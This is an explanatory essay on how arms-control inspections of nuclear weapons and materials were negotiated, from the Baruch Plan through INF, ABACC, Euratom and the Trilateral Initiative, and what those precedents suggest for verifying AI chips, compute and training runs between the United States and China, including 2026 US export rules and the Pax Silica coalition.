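Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty that put disarmament first. Governments would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months of signing (*Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, 1946). Meanwhile, a committee would study how to police production and punish violators.

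On that timetable, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union was in fact building a bomb, under a crash programme that Stalin had begun in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

In July Gromyko told a committee that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control (Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*). In October one of the delegation's scientific advisers, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose verification altogether. The following month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's system. By February 1947 Gromyko was telling the Council that such a body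 could take some decisions by majority vote (UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947), though he insisted on keeping the veto over sanctions.

The two sides had moved closer to agreement on who could visit a plant, but they still disagreed about what would happen after a visit. Gromyko argued that removing the veto would violate the UN Charter and would treat the great powers as the most likely violators. Baruch did treat them that way, and he had some reason to, because they were the countries best able to build a bomb.

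Acheson later wrote that Baruch's language on punishment added nothing to the treaty and was almost certain to make the Soviet Union refuse it. He had a point, because punishing the Soviet Union for building a bomb would have meant war, with or without a veto, and the United States could have started that war without the UN's permission. The clause would have done more against a smaller country protected by a great power.

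The commission approved its report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, lists those in favour as the other four great powers plus Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. Moscow could reasonably expect votes in the new authority to go the same way. The authority would have been answerable to all nations, but the majority usually sided with the United States, so its multilateral form would not have made it neutral between the two rivals.

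The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. In March 1947 Gromyko told the Council that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs (Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*). The plan was by then "a dead letter", according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, although delegates kept debating it into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

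About forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his own. This is one participant's recollection, but it fits Stalin's behaviour. If Gromyko was right, changing the terms on the veto or the timetable would not have saved the Baruch Plan.

### Inspectors at each other's missile bases

For decades after that, the Soviet Union refused on-site inspection because it feared the United States would send spies, according to The American Conservative's *When We Were Nuclear Inspectors*. Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the objection in the 1980s, which embarrassed Washington. Early in 1987, American negotiators had proposed inspecting suspect sites almost anywhere. When it became clear that Moscow might accept, American intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers began to picture Soviet officers in their own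 buildings, and the United States narrowed its proposal that summer.

The resulting treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which took effect on 1 June 1988, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how the two sides checked compliance. Each gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, and in July and August 1988 inspectors compared the lists with what was there. American teams made 129 visits and Soviet teams 31, because the Soviet Union had far more sites. Inspectors then watched the other side crush, burn, blow up or cut up its missiles.

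Each side could also make 185 surprise visits over 13 years, with 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival but did not name the site until it had been in the country for at least four hours. The host then had one hour to stop missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there.

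The inspectors had up to 24 hours at the site and could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. They could measure a missile's canister but not open it. They brought cameras, but their escorts had to take any photographs they wanted, and each side kept a print.

The inspectors never had to examine a warhead. Each country removed the nuclear warheads and guidance systems before sending its missiles for destruction, and the treaty did not require anyone to count or dismantle the warheads. This protected the most secret parts of the weapons, but it also meant both countries kept them.

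The treaty allowed the Soviet SS-25, a long-range missile, but one of its stages looked much like a stage of the banned SS-20. Both missiles came from a factory at Votkinsk, so the United States stationed up to 30 inspectors at its gates, and the Soviet Union did the same at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah (Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*). The Americans wanted to X-ray the canisters leaving Votkinsk. In March 1990 the Soviet side objected that the X-ray machine might reveal more about the SS-25 than the treaty entitled the Americans to know. After talks with a Soviet defence official, the Americans changed how they used it. The changes met the Soviet concerns and left the machine effective, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

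Inspectors could record only facts. If something puzzled them, they noted it in a joint report, to which the hosts could add comments. Neither team could say whether the treaty had been broken. As Richter notes, the two governments reserved that judgement for themselves and discussed doubts in a joint commission that met in Geneva.

By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet. The first round of inspections largely confirmed the lists, and Richter credits it with increasing each side's trust in the other's intentions.

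The right to inspect under the treaty ended in 2001. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* reports that the United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013, when inspectors no longer had the right to investigate. In January 2019 Russia displayed the disputed missile's canister to foreign military officials. The Americans did not attend, arguing that a static display could not prove the missile's range, and the United States left the treaty that August.

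### Soviet officers on West European soil

Many of the American missiles stood in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and West Germany. None of these countries was a party to the treaty, so it could not oblige them to admit Soviet inspectors. Three days after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, the five countries signed a separate agreement with the United States in Brussels. The Soviet Union made its own arrangements with East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where it had missiles.

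According to the US Department of Defense's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, the five host countries took on only the duties they expressly accepted. They could examine the inspectors' equipment alongside the Americans and impound anything unrelated to the inspection. They chose the route from the airport to the base. They could also object to any inspector whom they or the United States had convicted of a crime or expelled, and countries usually expel diplomats caught spying.

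The five countries' strongest right was a veto over some changes to a treaty they had not signed. The United States promised not to accept any amendment to the inspection rules that directly affected them unless they agreed. They had no right to inspect anything in the Soviet Union or to help judge whether Moscow was complying, but they could ask the Americans for a briefing after an inspection on their soil.

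These governments had to maintain round-the-clock communications and keep staff ready to escort Soviet teams at short notice. In return they got a veto over a few clauses and an occasional briefing, which may seem modest, but the inspections also helped to get rid of missiles that had provoked huge protests.

Moscow wanted a multilateral treaty that would require West Germany to scrap its shorter-range Pershing missiles, but the United States insisted on a bilateral one to keep strategic matters under national control. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute by announcing that West Germany would destroy its missiles voluntarily. East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria had similar weapons. All five countries voluntarily got rid of their missiles between 1991 and 2002, without verification by the treaty's inspectors.

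The bilateral INF Treaty came to involve more states when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. The United States treated 12 of the former republics as successors to the Soviet Union under the treaty. Six had sites that inspectors could visit, and four of those (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine) took an active part in the inspections, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

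### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil each built uranium enrichment plants that international inspectors could not enter. Both considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory and refused to join. Brazil's armed forces had also dug a deep shaft at a base in the Amazon region, apparently for a nuclear test.

The presidents of Brazil and Argentina began to build trust by visiting each other's enrichment plants. José Sarney visited Argentina's in July 1987, and Raúl Alfonsín visited Brazil's the following April. In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, threw a shovelful of lime into Brazil's nuclear test shaft to mark its closure. In July 1991 the two countries signed an agreement that renounced nuclear weapons and created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

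Argentina and Brazil each tell ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency, how much nuclear material they have and where. ABACC then sends Argentines to inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians to inspect Argentine ones. They check the records against the material, take samples, and put seals and cameras where someone could remove uranium between visits. Most inspectors work for their own country's nuclear authorities and join ABACC only for particular inspections. They therefore know the technology well, and each works for the government with the most to fear if the inspected country built a bomb.

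A commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians receives the inspection results, so neither country can outvote the other. The commission can ask a government to fix a problem. If one country commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the agreement, and then inform the UN and the Organization of American States.

Mutual inspection could reassure Argentina about Brazil, but it could do less to reassure Chile or the United States, which had to consider that the two might cover for each other. In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, which took effect in March 1994. The IAEA checks ABACC's findings, takes its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions. Its board can report a breach to the Security Council. The two inspectorates share equipment and often visit together, so plants don't have to host them on different days.

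Argentina and Brazil had refused much the same international inspections when the Non-Proliferation Treaty required them. They accepted them from 1994, as partners who already had their own joint system. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

Brazil still hid part of its enrichment plant in Resende from the inspectors. It put panels around the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, saying it was protecting a valuable design. In 2004 the IAEA asked for a better view. Critics suspected Brazil of hiding parts it had bought abroad, which the government denied. Under a compromise later that year, inspectors could see more of the pipes and valves and measure all the uranium going in and out, while much of the machinery stayed covered. They could check whether uranium was missing without knowing how the centrifuges worked, but they needed to see the pipework because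 a panel could have hidden an extra pipe.

It is harder to say how much of the trust came from ABACC. Before the agency existed, Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian government and were building a common market, and their presidents had visited the secret plants. The inspectors seem to have preserved trust that politicians had begun to build. That was useful because both countries have changed governments many times since 1991, and no government has ended the inspections.

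### Euratom and the blank article

The six founding members of what is now the European Union created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957. Its inspectors work for the European Commission. They check a plant's records against its nuclear material and may go wherever that requires. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can warn it, take away its nuclear material or put it under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 the Commission put a fuel factory in Lingen, Germany, under outside management after the factory sent uranium to the United States in containers its staff believed were empty.

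Euratom's inspectors checked that companies used nuclear material as they had declared. Their job was not to prevent nuclear weapons, and France, a founding member, was building some. When the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, Moscow refused to rely on Euratom's inspectors. It worried most about West Germany, which Euratom, an organisation of West Germany's own allies, inspected. Soviet diplomats called this arrangement self-inspection.

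The five Euratom members without nuclear weapons objected to IAEA inspection because the agency's staff included people from the Soviet bloc, who might carry German or Dutch industrial secrets home. The five also feared a commercial disadvantage, because the treaty would open their plants to inspection but not those of their American, British and French competitors. They rejected an American suggestion that the IAEA take over automatically if it had not reached an agreement with Euratom within three years. The two powers therefore left the article on inspection blank in their draft of August 1967.

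President Johnson dealt with part of the commercial complaint in December 1967 by offering to open American nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The inspections could not prevent either country from building bombs, since both already had them, but they showed that American and British companies would accept the same visits.

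In January 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union presented a compromise in Article III. It required every non-nuclear state to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA, but let states make that agreement "either individually or together with other States". The Soviet Union could point out that the IAEA would be involved everywhere, while Euratom's five non-nuclear members could negotiate as a group and keep Euratom's inspectors. The article did not say how the two inspectorates would divide the work.

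It took another nine years to settle that. In 1970 and 1971 a committee of IAEA members wrote a standard agreement that reduced the risk of industrial spying. Inspectors would concentrate on the flow of nuclear material past certain "strategic points" in a plant, and a government could object to particular individuals on the IAEA's list of inspectors. In April 1973 Euratom signed its agreement with the IAEA, together with its five original non-nuclear members and Denmark and Ireland, which had joined that January. The original five ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and the agreement took effect in 1977.

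Under that agreement Euratom keeps the accounts and inspects the plants, while the IAEA verifies its findings. The IAEA does this by observing Euratom's inspectors where possible, but it can also take its own measurements. For years the two organisations duplicated a good deal of work. In 1992 they agreed to share more of the equipment and the work, while the IAEA kept the right to draw its own conclusions.

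Japan had no regional organisation, but it asked for terms as good as those Euratom had obtained and got them for its national inspectorate. Governments that make a special arrangement for one reluctant group should expect others to ask for the same.

### A green light instead of a warhead

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than they needed for weapons. Other countries wanted proof that the surplus would never go back into bombs, and American and Russian inspectors alone could not convince all of them. On 17 September 1996, the American energy secretary, the Russian atomic energy minister and the head of the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could verify the surplus.

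Much of the plutonium was still in bomb components, whose shape and mass were secret. Both countries' laws forbade revealing these details. The Non-Proliferation Treaty effectively forbade it too, because it bars nuclear powers from helping others make bombs, and the IAEA's inspectors came from all over the world.

The engineers' solution was a machine that would measure the object but keep the secret measurements hidden, showing the inspectors only whether it had passed. Host staff would put a sealed container into a shielded chamber with two kinds of detector. The first measured gamma rays, whose energies show the proportions of different types of plutonium. Plutonium made for weapons contains little plutonium-240, at most about a tenth as much as plutonium-239. The second detector counted neutrons, which come mainly from plutonium-240, to estimate how much of it was there.

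A computer inside the barrier combined the two readings. If the neutrons indicated 0.2 kilograms of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays showed that this isotope made up 6 per cent of the plutonium, the total would be 0.2 divided by 0.06, or about 3.3 kilograms. If the agreed minimum was 2 kilograms, the machine would show a green light for mass without displaying the total, then erase its measurements. It would shut down if anyone opened the chamber during a measurement.

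The minimum mass had to stay fixed, because inspectors who could choose it for each test might measure the same object repeatedly and work out its mass. If they knew at the start only that the object weighed less than 8 kilograms, each test could halve the range of possible masses, and five tests would narrow it to a quarter of a kilogram.

The harder problem was who should build the machine. The host would fear a hidden recorder in a machine the IAEA brought, while the IAEA would fear that a machine the host built had a switch to turn the light green. One remedy was for the host to supply several identical copies. Inspectors would choose one at random to use and another to take apart. The host would then risk being caught if it rigged the machines, but the inspectors would still have to understand every chip in them.

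A green light showed only that a container held more than a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium, so a plain lump of plutonium could also have passed. That was enough for the initiative, because the agency needed to make sure that plutonium went into storage and stayed there. An agreement to dismantle a particular type of warhead would have needed more proof.

By September 2002 the three parties had tested prototypes and drafted a model agreement. They declared the work complete and stopped. A Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov demonstrated a version of the machine seven years later, but the IAEA has never used one to verify surplus weapons material in either country.

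Lack of political interest was probably a bigger obstacle than secrecy, though the secrecy problem was not fully solved. The model agreement was not binding, and each country would still have had to sign its own version, decide how much material to submit and agree on who would pay. The officials who had launched the initiative had left office, and their successors had other priorities. In May 2002 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed a treaty cutting deployed strategic warheads that contained no new verification measures. They saw little need for their countries to inspect each other, so they were unlikely to invite the IAEA to do it.

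### Thirty-four tonnes each

In 2000 the United States and Russia each committed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, and they planned a role for the IAEA in checking this. After years of argument over money and liability, they amended the agreement in 2010, and it took effect in 2011. Both countries would turn most of the plutonium into reactor fuel, and burning it would make the remaining plutonium much less suitable for weapons.

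The American fuel factory in South Carolina then ran far over budget. In 2016 the Obama administration proposed a cheaper plan, which was to mix the plutonium with other material and bury it instead. Russia objected that the United States could later dig up the mixture and recover weapons-grade plutonium. In October 2016 Putin suspended the agreement. His conditions for resuming it included an end to American sanctions and a reduction of American forces in the countries that had joined NATO since 2000, neither of which concerned plutonium. Russia formally withdrew in October 2025. The IAEA had not verified the disposal of any plutonium under the agreement.

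A deal on uranium went much better. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme into reactor fuel and sold it to American power companies. American monitors visited the Russian plants, and Russian monitors could check that the Americans used the fuel peacefully. The IAEA played almost no part. Russia earned billions of dollars, the Americans got fuel, and the arrangement survived several political crises between the two governments. The plutonium agreement offered neither side a profit, and IAEA inspectors could not have made up for that.

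### Why a rival's word can convince outsiders

Governments outside the missile treaty saw none of its inspection reports, but few seem to have doubted that the missiles were gone. They knew that American and Soviet officials would gladly have exposed a breach by the other side. A rival's inspectors can therefore be convincing to third states, at least while the rivalry lasts. Inspections among allies are less convincing, which was the Soviet complaint about Euratom. As Argentina and Brazil moved from rivalry towards alliance, their inspections of each other became less convincing to other states, and they needed the IAEA more.

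The IAEA was most useful where outsiders had to be persuaded and where inspectors could count something without learning a valuable secret. They could count kilograms of uranium even when Brazil covered its centrifuges. In both South America and Europe, the original inspectorate also kept working alongside the IAEA. The host governments already trusted it, so adding IAEA inspectors was less threatening than a world authority replacing all national control would have been.

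Governments kept outsiders out of inspections that involved their own most advanced weapons. The United States wanted the missile treaty to stay bilateral for that reason. It agreed to show its bases to the country it was trying to deter because it got to see Soviet bases in return. The IAEA has no missile bases to open in exchange, so it can offer a nuclear power only credibility with third states. In 2002 neither Washington nor Moscow seemed to want that credibility enough to accept the agency's inspections.

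Secrecy more often limited what inspectors saw than kept them out. Negotiators removed the warheads before inspectors arrived, put limits on an X-ray machine, put up panels and built a box with a light on it. For each solution, they first had to agree on one narrow fact that the inspectors needed to establish. The Baruch Plan set no such limit. Its authority would have had to know where all the uranium was and how every dangerous plant worked, and Stalin was hiding a bomb programme that depended on both.

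## Whether two states can oversee AI training and compute without the others

Arms inspectors could count missile canisters and weigh uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of these chips running for months, and only a few factories can make them. The United States and China could learn a good deal about each other's AI work by tracking chips, electricity and large data centres. But most of the best chips come from Taiwan, the machines that make them come largely from the Netherlands and Japan, and some of the chips Chinese companies use are in Malaysia.

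### From the chip factory to the finished model

| Stage | What an outsider could observe | Who is placed to observe it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Machines delivered, chips made, who ordered them | The factories and their governments | The output of Chinese factories, unless China opens them |
| Chip sales | The buyer, the number and the delivery address | Sellers and export licensing offices | Resale, and who rents the chips later |
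| Data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | Anyone who buys satellite images | What the chips are computing, and for whom |
| Large training runs | Electricity use, chip logs, network traffic | The operator, and inspectors it lets in | Nearly everything, from outside the building |
| Finished models | How the model behaves in tests | Anyone, if the model is open; otherwise people the company admits | Undisclosed models, and copies |

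Chip manufacturers know who ordered a chip but not always who will use it. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading AI processors, had produced for a different customer. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set out further customer checks for chip manufacturers and for the companies that package and test chips (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025).

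After a chip is sold, its owner can prove roughly where it is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a coded message from a trusted server within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. With a server in Kuala Lumpur, that is precise enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China. But a location check does not reveal who is using the chip remotely, so it would not detect an engineer in Hangzhou using a chip in Malaysia.

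Large data centres are hard to hide, and Norway or India can buy satellite pictures of them as easily as the two powers can. Finding out what happens inside them is much harder. Proposals for verifying AI agreements published in 2025 and 2026 generally combine several imperfect methods. In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six: security features built into the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They thought states could eventually verify compliance this way, but warned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

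### Checking a training run of 145 days

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume the company gets 40 per cent of their full speed. The cluster then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4). At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

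Under an agreement, the company's government would declare the training run before it started. The declaration could give the site, owner, number and type of chips, start date, planned number of operations, and the safety tests the company would do before release. It would not need to reveal the training data or the model's design, the things a rival would most like to steal.

Inspectors could start by counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with sales records. Each chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a cluster of 100,000 chips should use about 140 megawatts. If the site were using 200 megawatts, it would probably hold more chips than the company had declared.

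Checking what the chips did is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of the unfinished model at intervals and commit to a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that nobody could swap it later. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random and have a trusted machine repeat the training between one copy and the next. If a developer misreported 5 per cent of the intervals in an example run of about 3,480 one-hour intervals, checking 60 would expose at least one misreported interval about 95 per cent of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 0.05. Repeating those 60 hours would add less than 2 per cent to the run's total computation.

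The trusted machine would hold the secret model and show only whether the results matched, much like the sealed plutonium detector of the Trilateral Initiative. The two sides would have the same argument about who should build it. They would also have to agree on how closely the results must match, because results vary slightly when chips repeat a calculation.

Inspections of declared sites would not find a training run on undeclared chips. If China had two million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 95 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for the entire example run. Inspectors would therefore need nearly complete records of chip production and sales before a clean result at a declared site was good evidence that no run was happening elsewhere. They would also need to visit more than once a year, because a company could start and finish the run between annual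 visits.

### What a compute threshold misses

An agreement would probably require declarations only for training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, or processing power. The EU's AI Act already uses such a threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. At a halving every eight months, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁵ in two years. The company could train it in 18 days on the same cluster, or in 145 days on 12,500 chips. If the agreement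 still set its threshold at 5 × 10²⁶, the company would not have to declare the run.

The two governments could halve the threshold every eight months to keep up. But they would then have to inspect many more companies, and a growing number of those would be in other countries.

Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run. They can have it attempt problems and reward the successes, or let the finished model work longer on each question. A threshold that counts only the main run misses both. A company that starts with an open model can skip the main run.

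### Most of the chips, and a short head start

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues in April 2025, covers about 500 large AI computing clusters. Measured by performance, the United States hosted about 75 per cent of this capacity, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries about 10 per cent. These shares are rough, because the dataset includes only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, Chinese owners have reasons to hide theirs, and other countries have built a great deal since then. But the shares would have to be very wrong for most of the world's AI compute to be outside the two countries.

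This concentration supports the argument that a two-state deal would cover most of the risk. American companies also own many data centres abroad. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said the big cloud operators in his country are "generally western-dominated", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Washington can regulate those operators through their parent companies.

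The advantage would not last. Suppose the largest cluster in any third country has 12,500 chips, an eighth as many as in the example. If training efficiency improves at the rate Epoch estimates, the cluster's owner could match today's frontier model in about two years without buying more chips.

Open models make the wait much shorter for countries without large clusters. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The estimate relies on benchmark scores, which can overstate the ability of models tuned for the tests. David Sacks's figure of six to nine months for the American lead over China is longer, but it measures a gap between countries. With either figure, the wait falls from about two years to less than one.

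Limits on training would do little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading if companies in either country could still publish the models they were allowed to train. The two governments would also need to restrict the release of models, and those restrictions would work only until a laboratory in France or the Gulf could train and publish a comparable model.

### The countries that hold the parts

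ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment and the chemicals that chip factories use. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor.

The United States has used both persuasion and its own law to keep these products from China. After talks with Washington, the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own export controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. In December 2024 the United States extended its rules to more foreign-made goods and added controls on fast memory (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). Washington claims that its law can cover a product made with American technology, wherever the factory is. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands from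 the new rules on foreign-made equipment because they had comparable controls, but did not exempt South Korea.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such restrictions were likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing.

Taiwan would be hard to include in a treaty. It has the most important chip factories, but it could not join a UN agreement as a state because it is not a UN member and China claims it as its own territory. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for working around this. The IAEA expelled Taiwan's government when the agency recognised Beijing in 1971, but it has kept inspecting the island's nuclear plants under arrangements that involve the United States. Beijing has tolerated those inspections, though it might object to foreigners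 monitoring a chip industry it wants to control.

Countries that host data centres are easier to replace than the companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment. If Malaysia refused to host Chinese customers, they could look for space in Thailand or Brazil. A country that lost access to ASML's machines could not buy them elsewhere. A two-state deal therefore needs cooperation from a few equipment and chip producers more than from any particular host, but its rules must apply to all hosts at once.

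### The American rule of November 2026

The United States tried to write such rules by itself on 16 November 2026. It aimed to stop companies from evading existing controls through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. Treasury Secretary Bessent pushed the rule through, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

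Most of the mechanism depends on who uses the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November anyone who knowingly supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world has needed an American licence if the centre provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The same applies to Macau and other places under an American arms embargo.

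A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The chip in the 145-day example performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 16,000, and the threshold equals 750 such chips. TechCrunch got about the same figure for Nvidia's H100, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

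The example run would take about 53 years on 750 chips, so the rule applies to customers far smaller than a frontier laboratory. Customers can still do useful work below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, and 750 comparable chips could provide that much computing in about five months.

A Chinese company could try to rent 700 chips in each of several places. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, so the company could not easily combine the chips for one training run without needing a licence. But it could use them separately to serve customers or run smaller experiments.

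The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre needs American permission to start using its existing chips for a Chinese customer above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, or by mid-February 2027. Suppliers must obtain records of a data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the centre will not provide them, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

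An exemption for "commercial recommender systems" shows the limits of this approach. Chinese companies may rent any amount of compute abroad for these systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. The same chips can often train a language model. A data centre that leases out whole machines may be unable to tell which purpose they are used for, and the US government is even less able to.

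The rule also sets licence requirements by destination. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence unless the recipient is an American company. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates need one unless they involve only preapproved companies. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will also look for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports in response.

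The rule comes closer to controlling third states than anything the United States and China have agreed together, and none of the host countries consented to it. It controls access to compute but provides very little oversight of training. An American laboratory can train in Malaysia even if it is careless, while a Chinese company needs a licence even if its safety tests are excellent. The rule could still help a later agreement, because data centres will now have to keep records of who rents large amounts of compute.

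The rule also formally ended a US export control on trained model weights, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 but the government never enforced. The United States therefore tightened its control over the hardware while giving up a legal claim over some of the software made with it.

### Pax Silica and its signatories

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, relies on consent, at least among its members. On 15 November the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as a shared task and proposes five working groups.

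VOA (2026) reports that the signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security. The five groups were still planning. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what they could deliver over the next six months.

The signatories include South Korea and Japan but not Taiwan, the Netherlands or Malaysia. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) had, however, named the Dutch among new signatories to the initiative in June. Without Taiwan and the Netherlands, the signatories cannot control the supply of the most advanced chips.

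Signing also gave states little protection from US chip rules. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed on 15 November, and a day later the United States published new licence requirements for chips going to both. Israel signed as well, but the new rule keeps Israeli chip designers from qualifying as "authorized", a status open to designers in Taiwan and many other countries. According to Holland & Knight, the rule will immediately hurt the business of Israeli designers that don't already have individual approval.

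Governments that join such a coalition can face opposition at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### How Beijing and Kuala Lumpur responded

China objected to both measures. VOA reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning repeated Beijing's opposition to exclusive groupings in AI. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain".

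China responded more sharply to the export rule. Guo Jiakun, another spokesperson, called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said Washington was interfering in China's trade with other countries. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

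China has used similar methods. In October 2025, after Washington extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, Beijing announced controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. Some of the controls required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to sell goods made outside China that contained even small amounts of Chinese material. The two governments shelved both sets of measures under their trade truce. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei told CNA that Beijing would now prefer to wait for Washington's next move unless it had to respond.

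Malaysia has more to lose than its neighbours. The Straits Times reports that CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated the rule could cut the country's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was seeking clarification from Washington and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once the requirements were official (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). A week later Amir, the second finance minister, said Malaysia would comply.

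Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim then accepted the rule for American companies on 1 December but rejected restrictions on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The first part was easier to concede because American recipients are already exempt from the new country licence. He has few means of enforcing the second, because Washington can refuse to license the chips those other investors want.

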